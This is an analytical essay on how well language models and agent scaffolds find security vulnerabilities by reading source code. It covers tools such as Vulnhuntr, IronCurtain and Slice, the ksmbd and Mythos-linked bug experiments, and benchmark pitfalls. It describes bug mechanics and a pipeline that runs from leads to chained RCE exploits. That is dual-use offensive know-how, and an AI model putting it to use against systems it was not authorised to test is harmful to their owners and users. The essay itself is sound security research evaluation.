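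A model can also choose what to read next. Vulnhuntr, a tool for Python projects that the security company Protect AI released in 2024, was an early example. It first looks for files that probably handle user input and gives the model one of them in full. The model lists the types of vulnerability that the file might contain. For each type, it requests the functions and classes it needs, one after another, until it has traced the input all the way through the program. It then produces a report, a proof of concept and a confidence score. Vulnhuntr never runs the target program, so its proofs of concept are untested.

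The model must request a function by name and quote the exact line that uses it. A large project may have several functions with the same name, and a conventional parser uses the quoted line to find the right one. Protect AI had first tried retrieval, which searches a database for passages related to the question, but it often returned the wrong function. The irrelevant code made the model worse at detecting real vulnerabilities. Models fine-tuned on examples of vulnerable and patched code gave many false alarms and failed on flaws that spanned several files.

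The parser can miss functions that a Python program adds to a class while running, because they don't appear in the source of that class. Results also vary between runs, since the model may not list the same types of vulnerability each time. Protect AI reports that Vulnhuntr found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws that attackers could exploit remotely, some of them RCE. This is the company's account of its own tool, but it shows that people were using source-only systems to look for RCE flaws two years ago.

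### Keeping notes outside the prompt

An investigation can use far more text than any context window holds. IronCurtain, which the security researcher Niels Provos built and describes on the APNIC blog, uses roughly 10 million tokens on a medium-sized codebase. It does this by keeping its memory on disk. A central agent, the orchestrator, decides which specialised agent should work next. The orchestrator never reads the target's source code and relies instead on an append-only journal, a file that agents can add to but whose earlier entries they cannot change. Each agent starts with an empty context window and loads what it needs from the journal and other stored files.

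For the OpenBSD bug described earlier, one entry might record that the code never checks the start of a range. An agent that later studies the list of holes could use that fact without rereading the code behind it. Provos, who had committed the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, used this bug as an early test. The system could not start an OpenBSD machine, so an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the source to work from. It identified the bug but produced no proof of concept. This was a source-only find, but an easier one than the original discovery because Provos had pointed the system at code he knew to be faulty. He later confirmed the bug by guiding another model to fuzz the function and crash a virtual machine. IronCurtain now routinely runs code, so its later finds came from agents that could execute code as well as read it.

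Stored notes can also spread a mistake, such as the wrong conclusion about channel counts in Little CMS, to every agent that reads them. An append-only journal at least keeps the original entry along with any correction, so someone can trace the mistake to its source.

The system in *Code-Augur*, which is also execution-enabled, splits the work among sub-agents and gives each one only the context for its own task. It was set to condense any context that reached 800,000 tokens, but none did, even on Wireshark, so window size was not the limiting factor when the work was divided this way.

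### From source code to a working exploit

Quarkslab, a security company, combined several of these techniques to examine FreeRDP, an open-source program for using another computer's desktop over a network. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes how the work led to two vulnerabilities that an attacker could chain to run code on the FreeRDP user's machine. The system stores a map of the code as a graph that agents can query, so their prompts don't have to include the whole program. A conventional analysis program also processes the code, and components that Lair calls lenses read its output.

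The workflow has five stages:

- Map the code and slice it.
- Analyse the slices for possible flaws.
- Sort the leads and write proofs of concept.
- Chain flaws together.
- Build an exploit.

The mapping and analysis stages mainly involve reading code. The later stages lead to a working exploit, which nobody can confirm without running FreeRDP. The RCE result therefore comes from a system that can run code, even though the search began with the source.

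It also depended on a researcher, who validated the leads, directed the investigation and decided what deserved more time. Lair presents this as a deliberate choice. The agents were meant to do the groundwork so that the researcher could notice, for example, that the program checks a length in one place but not in another. The result doesn't show whether the agents would have found the chain by themselves.

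Slice, noperator's tool, is simpler and only reads code, so it is easy to see what goes into each prompt and what is stored. Its target was a known use-after-free bug in ksmbd. When a user's attempt to log in again through Kerberos authentication fails, one function frees the user's record and another then reads from it. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI's o3 had found this bug in 8 of 100 runs, but in only 1 of 100 when given more code.

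| Stage | What the model sees | What goes into storage | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL query | No model involved | The object, the line that frees it and the line that uses it | 1,722 |
| Filter by call depth | No model involved | The source of the functions and the calls that connect them | 217 |
| Triage by GPT-5 mini | One candidate, about 1,800 tokens | A verdict and the reason for it | 9 |
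| Analysis by GPT-5 | One surviving candidate, about 3,500 tokens | A description of the flaw and its exact location | 1 |

Each model call starts with a fresh context and covers one candidate. In triage, GPT-5 mini only checks whether the program can reach the "use" after the "free" and whether both involve the same object. Slice adds the result to the candidate's stored record. It then rereads the nine records that passed triage to build prompts for GPT-5, which determines what would trigger the flaw and whether it is exploitable.

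Slice helps because no model call has to find the two relevant functions among 58 files. It doesn't reduce total reading, since the triage prompts add up to about 395,000 tokens, nearly twice the size of ksmbd. One run took about seven minutes and cost $3.39.

Slice found the bug in all ten runs of a repeat test. But noperator knew about the bug in advance, chose the right directory, and wrote a query broad enough to include it after CodeQL's built-in queries had missed it. The test shows that the models could reliably pick a real bug out of 217 candidates. It is much weaker evidence that Slice would find an unknown one. Avoiding compilation also meant that noperator could not tell CodeQL which optional parts of the code to include and instead reversed the conditions that control them, so CodeQL analysed a version of ksmbd that nobody runs.

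### Whether the scaffold matters more than the model

Lair argues that the advantage comes from the system around the model, not from the model. The FreeRDP work can't establish this because it was one workflow on one target, with an expert guiding it. Quarkslab also has an interest in the claim, since it built the workflow and sells security expertise.

Provos makes a similar argument for IronCurtain and offers a partial test. He replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and left the scaffold unchanged. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. The Anthropic models had examined different libraries, and Provos reports no run of GLM 5.1 without IronCurtain, so the result shows that the scaffold can work with more than one model but not how much it contributes. A smaller model could not complete the workflow, and Provos used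 the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 to assess how serious the flaw was. He promotes IronCurtain but concedes that the quality of the model limits what any scaffold can achieve.

Slice used a different model and a different scaffold from the o3 test, so its higher success rate (ten finds in ten runs, against eight in a hundred) can't be attributed to either change alone. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that the effect of a stronger model depends on what the model does in the workflow. In tools where the model judges the code, some types of error made up a smaller share of the total with a stronger model, but errors in classifying points in the program rose substantially.

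Sun and colleagues, who were testing other people's agents, ran the best-controlled comparison. They gave a model the relevant code for 300 known vulnerabilities, either in a text-only prompt or through an agent working on a copy of the repository with everything else masked. The masked program would not have compiled, so both setups were in effect source-only. The agent raised the F1 score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running without reasoning, by 11.7 points, but it worsened GPT-5.5's results by 0.5 to 1.4 points. That small decline means little because GPT-5.5 also graded the reports and agreed with human graders only 66–78% of the time.

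Agents did only slightly better with the irrelevant code masked than when they could search the full repository. In a check on 100 of the vulnerabilities, agents had looked at 95.6% of the key statements in the cases they got right and 87.2% in the ones they missed. An agent can miss a flaw when just one statement is missing, so better selection might still have helped in some of the missed cases. But the agents had usually seen most of the key statements and failed to recognise what they meant, and no method of choosing code will fix that.

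## Experiments with the code placed in the prompt

The simplest way to test reading alone is to put code in a text-only prompt, ask for vulnerabilities, and give the model nothing else. Heelan (2025), *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, is the cleanest published experiment of this kind. It tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do. The design is still useful because the experiment never ran the program and Heelan counted the failures as well as the successes.

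### Heelan's test on ksmbd

Heelan, a security researcher, found the Kerberos login bug by hand while auditing the Linux file server ksmbd. The bug, now publicly listed as CVE-2025-37778, was later the target of noperator's slicing tool. To find this use-after-free, a reader has to see how a session reaches the state where the server frees the user's record, notice that some paths do not replace the record, and find other code that still uses it. Heelan thought he could walk a colleague through this in ten minutes.

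Heelan wanted a prompt that an automatic tool could have assembled, so he took the code that handles "session setup" requests, added the functions it calls down to a depth of three, and included the code that receives requests, parses them and closes connections. The code came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. The prompt also described ksmbd and its likely attackers, told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He ran the prompt 100 times.

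The prompt still contained some hindsight. He picked the handler that had the bug, chose a depth of three because the bug required it, and named the type of flaw. Someone looking for an unknown bug would have to repeat the experiment for every handler and every type of flaw.

o3 found the bug in 8 runs. In 66 it concluded that there was no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. These figures add up to 102, which the post does not explain (a run with two reports may have counted twice). Taken as they stand, they mean that 8 of 36 reports were real, a precision of about 22%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan reads this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but chance alone could easily produce a gap between 8 and 3.

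He then put the code for all the request handlers in one prompt, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and ran it 100 times too. o3 found the Kerberos bug once. One of the other reports described a flaw Heelan had not known about.

### The flaw that o3 found

The new flaw, CVE-2025-37899, is in the code that logs a user off. The file-sharing protocol allows two connections to share one session, and the session points to a single user record. When one connection logs off, the server waits for that connection's requests to finish and then frees the record. It does not wait for the other connection's requests, so one of them may still be using the record after it is freed. No single line is wrong, so a reader has to consider two threads running at once and notice that nothing stops one from freeing the record while the other is using it.

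Linux developers fixed the flaw, so a model given only source code had found a real and previously unknown vulnerability in a network service. It is less clear whether it had found an RCE vulnerability. According to o3's report, the flaw leads to memory corruption and arbitrary code execution in the kernel, but with different timing it would only cause a crash. The post demonstrates neither outcome. In terms of the four claims set out at the start, o3 raised a suspicion and argued in detail that the flaw was reachable, but only asserted that it was exploitable.

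The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's proposed fix for the Kerberos bug. His fix freed the user record and then immediately cleared the pointer to it. The log-off code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another thread can use the record between the two steps. Heelan went back to o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos bug and found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and avoided it in others.

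### What repeated runs buy

Runs are inexpensive, so repeating them can make up for a success rate of 8%. If each run finds the bug with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is 1 − (1 − q)^k. This chance reaches about 90% after 28 runs at q = 0.08, but takes about 229 runs to get there at q = 0.01, the rate with the longer prompt.

These numbers are rough. Eight successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3.5% to 15%, so the first figure could be anywhere from 14 to 65 runs. The estimate for the longer prompt rests on a single success. The formula also doesn't help with a bug that the model cannot detect, since q is then zero.

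The comparison still favors shorter prompts. Twenty-eight runs of the short prompt take about 760,000 input tokens, while 229 runs of the long one take about 23 million. With 23 million tokens, a tool could run short prompts on about thirty different handlers, 28 times each.

Repeating the runs does not raise the proportion of reports that are real. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. If that held, 229 runs of the long prompt would yield two or three reports of the Kerberos bug and more than a hundred false ones. Stenberg estimated that each report to curl takes hours to days of work, so checking the reports would cost far more than running the model. Keeping only the findings that recur across many runs wouldn't help, because a real bug that turns up once in a hundred runs looks just like noise. Heelan said the proportion of false reports was probably too high for him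 to have read every report carefully.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 100-run test with a model from late 2026. The closest is noperator's slicing test with GPT-5, described earlier. Later work on ksmbd has moved to agents. *Getting LLMs Drunk to Find Remote Linux Kernel OOB Writes (and More)* (2026) describes a team of agents that found two flaws that let an attacker without a login make ksmbd write outside a buffer. Heelan has also moved to agents. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he reports that his own discovery agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, found a previously unknown flaw in the JavaScript engine QuickJS.

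### Small models and the bugs that Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld their details, and outsiders could test the company's claims only on the few bugs it had described.

Within two days, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026) argued that much of this ability was already cheap and widely available. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so he had an interest in the answer. He extracted the functions containing two of the published bugs and gave each to eight models, most of them small, in a text-only prompt.

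One was CVE-2026-4747 in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. Mythos Preview, running as an agent that could execute code, had found this flaw and built a working RCE exploit for it. The faulty function copies a login credential of up to 400 bytes into a 128-byte buffer that has only 96 bytes left, much like the earlier server example with the 512-byte buffer. All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

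The other was the OpenBSD crash, on which the models' results differed. GPT-OSS-120b reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 reconstructed most of the chain. DeepSeek R1 considered sequence number wraparound but dismissed it, and Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

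The OpenBSD prompt contained a large hint. The forum essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap. That is probably the hardest of the seven facts needed to find the bug. The essay also notes that Anthropic had called the FreeBSD bug relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD one subtle.

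Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, and Lair drew the same conclusion from the FreeRDP work. Fort acknowledged that results from giving the models a function with hints are an upper bound on what they would achieve in an unguided scan. Schneier and David Lie omit this qualification in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They write that AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's published examples, but Fort had tested two of them and had not tested the search.

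### How much of the search lies in choosing the code

An obvious objection is that whoever chooses the right function to put in the prompt has already done much of the work of finding the vulnerability. One reply to the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the model's task to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. For each of the same two cases, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave each of five models eight attempts to find the vulnerability with the whole file and eight with only the faulty function. The forum essay says the models worked through Claude Code with various tools, so the test may have been closer to a read-only agent than to a text-only prompt. With the whole file, none of the 40 attempts on the OpenBSD bug gave a complete answer. Claude Opus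 4.6 named the wrong function in all eight of its attempts.

Semgrep's tables show more partial success than its headline, which says that no model found either bug without extremely revealing hints. Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 described how it fails in all 16 attempts, missing full marks because they did not work out the overflow's exact size. On the OpenBSD function, most models saw the missing check and the null pointer, but the wraparound appears in only 4 of 40 answers, one of which ends by calling the code safe. AISLE's prompt had told models about the wraparound.

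David and Gervais (2026), academics who do not sell a scanner, ran the most controlled version of this experiment in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. For each of six bugs linked to Mythos Preview, they gave three models the right file, read-only tools and three attempts. An attempt counted only if the model identified the bug's location, cause, trigger and likely impact. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 in 1, and Kimi K2 in none. The identifier they give for the Claude model belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so its score may not reflect how well Opus 4.7 would do.

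The clearest example is Kimi K2, which found the FreeBSD overflow and most of the OpenBSD chain when shown the isolated functions. Given the whole files, it submitted more candidate bugs than either of the other models, but none was the right one. The two tests may have used different versions of Kimi K2. David and Gervais found that models usually failed because they committed early to another plausible flaw in the same file. Systems code has many lines that look like bugs, and showing a model only the vulnerable function removes the ones elsewhere in the file.

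AISLE replies that a good scaffold can select the code excerpts for the model. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* offers some support. Vidoc, which also sells AI security tools, had each model divide the file into chunks, then started a separate agent on every chunk. The agents could open other files, and Vidoc describes no step that ran the target. The FreeBSD function was the thirtieth of 42 chunks, and nobody had picked it out by hand. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly identified two harder bugs, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. The closest wolfSSL run found the right function and noticed that a check was missing, but it misidentified the check and so misjudged the consequences.

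The table orders the tests from least code to most. For Semgrep and Vidoc, it counts only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the models they both used.

| Test | What the model had | FreeBSD bug found | OpenBSD bug found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, background and hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep, function | The function | 16 of 16 attempts | 1 of 16 in full |
| Vidoc Security | One chunk per agent, other files on request | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
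| Semgrep, whole file | The file | 2 of 16 as the main finding, 7 more as an afterthought | 0 of 16 |
| David and Gervais | The file, with read-only tools | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 |

The graders applied different standards and the models vary, so small differences between rows mean little. But Opus 4.6 went from naming the wrong function every time to finding the OpenBSD bug every time, and a more lenient grader can't explain that. The difference was that a person or a program made it examine each part of the file closely. The objection that much of the success depends on selecting which code to examine is correct, and AISLE is right that software can do the selecting.

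The pattern also holds for a wider set of bugs. *Will It Mythos?* (swelljoe, 2026) tested models on nine bugs found by Mythos Preview. Each model was told which file contained the bug and got one run per bug. Most models had basic tools and could read the whole repository. GPT-5.5 found four of the nine and reported nothing false. Gemma 4, a small open model, did the same, although software crashes had given it extra attempts. One run per bug is weak evidence, as swelljoe says, but the results fit both AISLE's view that model size is a poor guide to performance and the critics' view that most of these bugs are hard to find even when the model is told which file to read.

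### When the code has been fixed

AISLE's approach sends every chunk of a program to a model, much of it safe code, so its success depends on how often models report vulnerabilities that aren't there. Fort's first tests had not measured this for the FreeBSD function. When a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched version, it still reported a vulnerability.

Fort then ran both versions through the models, mostly three times each. Every run flagged the faulty function, but only 6 of 19 runs cleared the patched one. The usual argument for flagging the patched version was that the length might be negative and so pass the new check. Missing context does not account for this error, because the length is unsigned, and even a negative signed length would fail the check under C's comparison rules. If a model flags both versions every time, its verdict of "vulnerable" doesn't show whether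 the code has the bug, even if its explanation of the real bug is correct.

Models that did well on the FreeBSD function did not always do well on other code. Fort also tested a short piece of Java that appears to put a user's input into a database query but actually discards it. GPT-OSS-20b correctly classified the code as safe, while GPT-OSS-120b, the only model with a perfect record on both versions of the FreeBSD function, reported a critical flaw.

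Fort's fuller reply came in *System Over Model*, which presents a scanner called nano-analyzer. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, a second call looks for bugs, and several further rounds try to knock each finding down. The scanner can search the repository for text but never runs the program, so it is source-only. Fort tested it on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. Three models appear in both sets of results:

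| Model | Single prompt: found the bug | Single prompt: cleared the patch | nano-analyzer: found the bug | nano-analyzer: cleared the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The extra rounds seem to have eliminated GPT-OSS-20b's false alarm, but two of the three models became less reliable at finding the bug. "Cleared" here means only that the scanner reported nothing related to this one flaw. It may still have reported other false findings in the file.

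The harder trial was an unguided scan of the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4 nano. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort's team reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants. Some were real, including one confirmed by FreeBSD's maintainer for network file sharing and a memory error about 26 years old that AISLE reproduced with AddressSanitizer. AISLE's model calls for that weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in total.

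This answers the claim that cheap models can find a vulnerability only when someone points them to it. Fort doesn't say how many of the reviewed findings were false, and it is unclear whether a scan of the unpatched kernel would have ranked CVE-2026-4747 high enough for anyone to look at it. He does not report finding the OpenBSD crash this way, and he expects the scanner to miss most of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found. AISLE has since argued from its public record of confirmed vulnerabilities, but comparing such records means comparing whole companies, including their staff and tools, so it can't isolate what a model finds by reading code.

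The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, and nobody seems to have rerun AISLE's test with later ones. Models were still raising false alarms on fixed code in September, when the *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) compared 27 models as agents searching whole repositories. GPT-5.5 located flaws best but was comparatively prone to flagging files in patched repositories. GPT-5 Nano raised few false alarms but also found few flaws. Some of IBM's Granite base models also flagged no files in the patched repositories, apparently because they had not attempted the task.

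## Benchmarks with known answers

A labelled benchmark is a set of code samples, each marked as vulnerable or safe. Researchers usually build one from public fixes, treating the code before a fix as vulnerable and often the code after it as safe. They can then count a model's mistakes over hundreds or thousands of samples, which gives a more reliable error rate than testing it on a handful of famous bugs.

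Many studies report the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It can overstate how well a program detects vulnerabilities. If half the samples are vulnerable, a program that flags every sample without reading any code has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67.

A paired test removes this loophole. It gives the model the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code separately, and the model passes only if it flags the first and clears the second. A program that flags everything fails every pair. Pattern matching also does badly, because the two versions look almost the same. In the server with the 512-byte buffer, both versions would copy a network message into the buffer, and only the length check would differ. A model that flags any risky-looking copy operation will flag both versions, as happened in most of Fort's runs on the FreeBSD function.

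A model trained on pairs can still learn a shortcut. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to detect vulnerabilities, at first using only patched functions as safe examples. In most datasets, a patched function differs from the vulnerable one by a few lines, often a single added check, so the model could learn to look for the extra check instead of working out whether it was needed. They therefore added ordinary functions to the training data.

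### Scores for the verdict

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared three language models with three conventional analysers on ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities. Each model received a whole project in a text-only prompt. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, which date from 2024 and early 2025, had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80. SonarQube scored 0.26, CodeQL 0.39 and Snyk Code 0.55. The models did better mainly because they found more of the vulnerabilities.

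These projects are tiny, with 3,500 to 5,500 characters each and a vulnerability roughly every 700 characters. Some of the flaws are command injections, but others are hardcoded passwords or outdated dependencies, which a reader can spot without tracing any data. The result is good evidence that models recognise more kinds of flaw than tools that use fixed rules, but weak evidence about whether they can find one flaw in a large program.

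Nie and colleagues trained VulnLLM-R, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the written reasoning of two larger open models. With the code in the prompt, it outperformed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in the first half of 2025, on Python, C/C++ and Java samples. To score, a model had to name the right type of weakness. VulnLLM-R's F1 score was about 0.73 for Python and 0.85 to 0.87 for Java. For C, the paper reports 0.74 in one table and 0.60 in another.

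The Java score may be less impressive than it looks. The training data contained no Java, but it included C and C++ programs from the Juliet test suite, and the Java test consists entirely of artificial programs from the same suite.

Nie and colleagues also trained a version that gives its verdict without reasoning first. In one of their tables, this version scores higher than the reasoning version on the full Python test, 0.80 to 0.72. On types of weakness that were missing from the training data, its score fell to 0.50, while the reasoning version stayed at 0.72. On a benchmark made up only of familiar types, the version that generalises less well would have scored higher.

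*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested systems on whole repositories with 265 known flaws of eight types. The strongest were two general coding agents using models from early 2026, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers told them which type of weakness to look for and switched off internet search. The agents could run commands, so the test was not strictly source-only, but in the sessions the study describes, they only searched and read files.

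Two of the eight types, command injection and code injection, directly let an attacker run their own code. The table shows how many known flaws each system found, with its total number of warnings in brackets.

| Weakness | Known flaws | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (Java) | 11 | 2 (5) | 5 (12) | 0 (1) |
| Code injection (Java) | 17 | 7 (11) | 15 (38) | 0 (0) |
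| Use after free (C/C++) | 25 | 10 (22) | 9 (51) | 0 (0) |
| Path traversal (Java) | 49 | 37 (63) | 44 (118) | 16 (199) |

Claude Code found most of the code injection flaws, but both agents missed more than half of the 11 command injections. One agent found two and the other found five, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample. Missed flaws tended to be in larger files, and the agents often lacked information about what a project's own functions did. When the researchers supplied a list of the functions that allocate and free memory, Codex's recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%.

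The study then ran the same systems on recent versions of 24 projects and modules, where nobody knew the answers in advance. Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 20% were false, and Claude Code gave 131, of which 79% were false. All 28 of the agents' warnings of command or code injection were false, but the current versions may contain no such flaws, in which case any such warning would be false. Codex judged the warnings, including its own, so its low false-alarm rate deserves some caution, although people who checked 621 of its judgments, across all the tools, agreed with 94% of them.

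### Why rare flaws produce mostly false reports

A detector can do well on a benchmark and still produce mostly false reports on a real program, because real programs contain far more safe code. Suppose that one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of safe functions. In a program with 100,000 functions:

- 100 functions are vulnerable, and the detector flags 90 of them.
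- 99,900 functions are safe, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.
- Of the 5,085 reports, 90 are real, which is 1.8%.

If a share b of functions is vulnerable, recall is R and the false-positive rate is f, then precision is Rb/(Rb + f(1 − b)). On a benchmark where half the functions are vulnerable, the same detector has a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. For half its reports on the real program to be correct, it could flag at most about one in 1,100 safe functions.

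The models that Nie and colleagues tested fell far short of that. In a second experiment, each model judged thousands of functions in five projects from a US government competition, working as a read-only agent that could fetch functions by name. In FreeRDP, the remote desktop program, o3 wrongly flagged 1,057 of 3,347 functions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly flagged 1,834.

Some of this did not show in the scores, because a flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official patch changed. Flagging functions at random, as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, would therefore find at least 55% of FreeRDP's flaws on average. VulnLLM-R raised the fewest false alarms of the three agents.

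A second check helps, though perhaps less than it would if detectors made their mistakes independently. In that case, another detector with the same error rates would reduce the 5,085 reports to 81 real ones and about 250 false ones, so nearly a quarter would be real. But models' mistakes overlap. All six models that Hu and colleagues tested flagged the same 103 safe functions, so using any of them as a second check would not have removed those false reports.

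### Grading the explanation as well as the verdict

People who sort thousands of reports or write the fixes depend on the explanations. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a C function as vulnerable but misidentified the flaw, which was a text-copying call that could read past the end of its source. The model attributed the flaw to a different call further down and described the faulty one as "good practice", so a developer who followed the report would have fixed the wrong line.

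To measure how often this happens, Lu and colleagues took 114 known vulnerabilities and their patches, for a total of 228 samples. The text-only prompt contained the function and related code, including its callers, the functions it calls and the relevant type definitions. They asked only whether the code was vulnerable in one version of the prompt, and named the type of weakness to check for in the other. Ten models each gave a verdict and a root cause. The oldest was GPT-3.5 and the newest was Grok-4, from July 2025.

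Grading the root causes required a reference answer for each flaw. GPT-5 drafted these from the public descriptions, the patches and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the flaws, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's answer, and their conclusions matched it every time. People decided the answers for the other 14, where the evidence had seemed to conflict.

GPT-5 then compared each model's root cause with the reference. An answer failed if it named the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential step, or was too general to tie to the code. It could pass despite intermediate mistakes if the cause was right. The researchers graded 400 answers by hand and found that GPT-5 was wrong on 9% of the answers it had failed and 1.5% of those it had passed.

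Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong cause. The share was 34.6% with the plain prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness. Correcting for GPT-5's grading errors would lower the overall figure only to about 29%.

That average combines correct verdicts on vulnerable and patched code, and some models did far worse on the vulnerable code. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. Across the ten models, only 51% of verdicts were correct with the plain prompt, barely better than guessing. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 0.60 to 0.65 for their verdicts, below the 0.67 that flagging every sample would score. When a correct cause was also required, their scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.50.

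Every model handled both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs. Lu and colleagues conclude that models that identify a vulnerability misunderstand the patch more than 70% of the time. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the failed pairs include those where the model never identified the vulnerability.

The most common mistakes included ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a check already in the code, and misreading the logic inside a single function. Inventing variables or calls was less common. Naming the weakness in the prompt hardly helped with out-of-bounds writes, one of the main routes to RCE, where 62% of answers failed with the plain prompt and 61% with the weakness named.

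In a brief exploratory test, the agents Claude Code and Codex, which could fetch more code from the repository, did much better, with reasoning F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.81. But the paper gives few details of the test, and both agents can run commands, so they may not have relied on reading the code alone.

Hu and colleagues' experiment on 64 pairs with use-after-free bugs, mentioned earlier, covered newer models. The last column is calculated from the other three.

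| Model | Correct verdicts | Patched functions flagged | Pairs with both versions flagged | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 44% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 33% | about 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 42% | about 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 58% | about 8% |

Guessing would also get 25% of pairs right, but it would get another 25% backwards. GPT-5.5 got only about 5% backwards. The three stronger models can therefore tell some vulnerable functions from their patched versions. They give both versions the same verdict in most pairs, but when their verdicts differ, they are usually right.

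The models were better at flagging vulnerable functions than at explaining what was wrong with them. GPT-5.5 flagged about 69% of the vulnerable functions but identified a use after free in only 16%, so roughly three in four of its correct verdicts named another type of flaw. The ratio is similar for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. A wrong label doesn't always mean the analysis was wrong, because one bug can sometimes fit two categories.

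Two security experts also read the explanations. Between 19% and 34% of each model's answers relied on claims that can't be verified from the supplied code, such as what an unseen function does. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those citations were wrong. The paper's abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results don't support such a broad statement; the closest figure is the 61% error rate among Claude Sonnet 5's citations.

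The study's larger test used a mostly automatic audit instead of experts. It covered structured records from six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 but neither of the GPT models. The audit also checked whether each record contradicted itself. For example, in one record a pointer was set to null and used in the next step, but the conclusion was that the code never uses a null pointer.

The audit found a mismatch between the recorded steps and the conclusion in 64% of records with a correct verdict and 59% of those with an incorrect one. When the researchers tested the audit by planting errors in sound records, it caught every contradiction in the verdict but only 53–68% of the missing or invented variables and operations.

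An ordinary language-model judge found no error in 87% of the cases where the audit found one. This number may exaggerate how much such judges miss, because the judge read a free-form explanation while the audit used the structured record, and a model may make a mistake in one and not the other. The result also doesn't undermine Lu and colleagues' use of GPT-5 as a grader, since GPT-5 had a reference answer to compare with.

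### What weakens these tests

Some of the labels are wrong. PrimeVul, a large collection of C and C++ functions, contains a supposedly patched function from an image library that is still vulnerable. The commit behind it was an intermediate attempt at a fix and introduced a new vulnerability. A model that flags this function is right, but its answer is scored as a false alarm. Nie and colleagues trained a model on PrimeVul's original training set and got poor results, which they blame on wrong labels and missing context. Benchmarks graded by running code, such as CyberGym, depend less on such labels.

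Missing context can make a sample impossible to judge. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a function checks that a file exists and then opens it. VulnLLM-R flagged the risk that an attacker could swap the file for a link between the two steps. That would be a real flaw in many programs. Here the path probably leads to a protected system directory where ordinary users cannot create links, but the sample does not show this.

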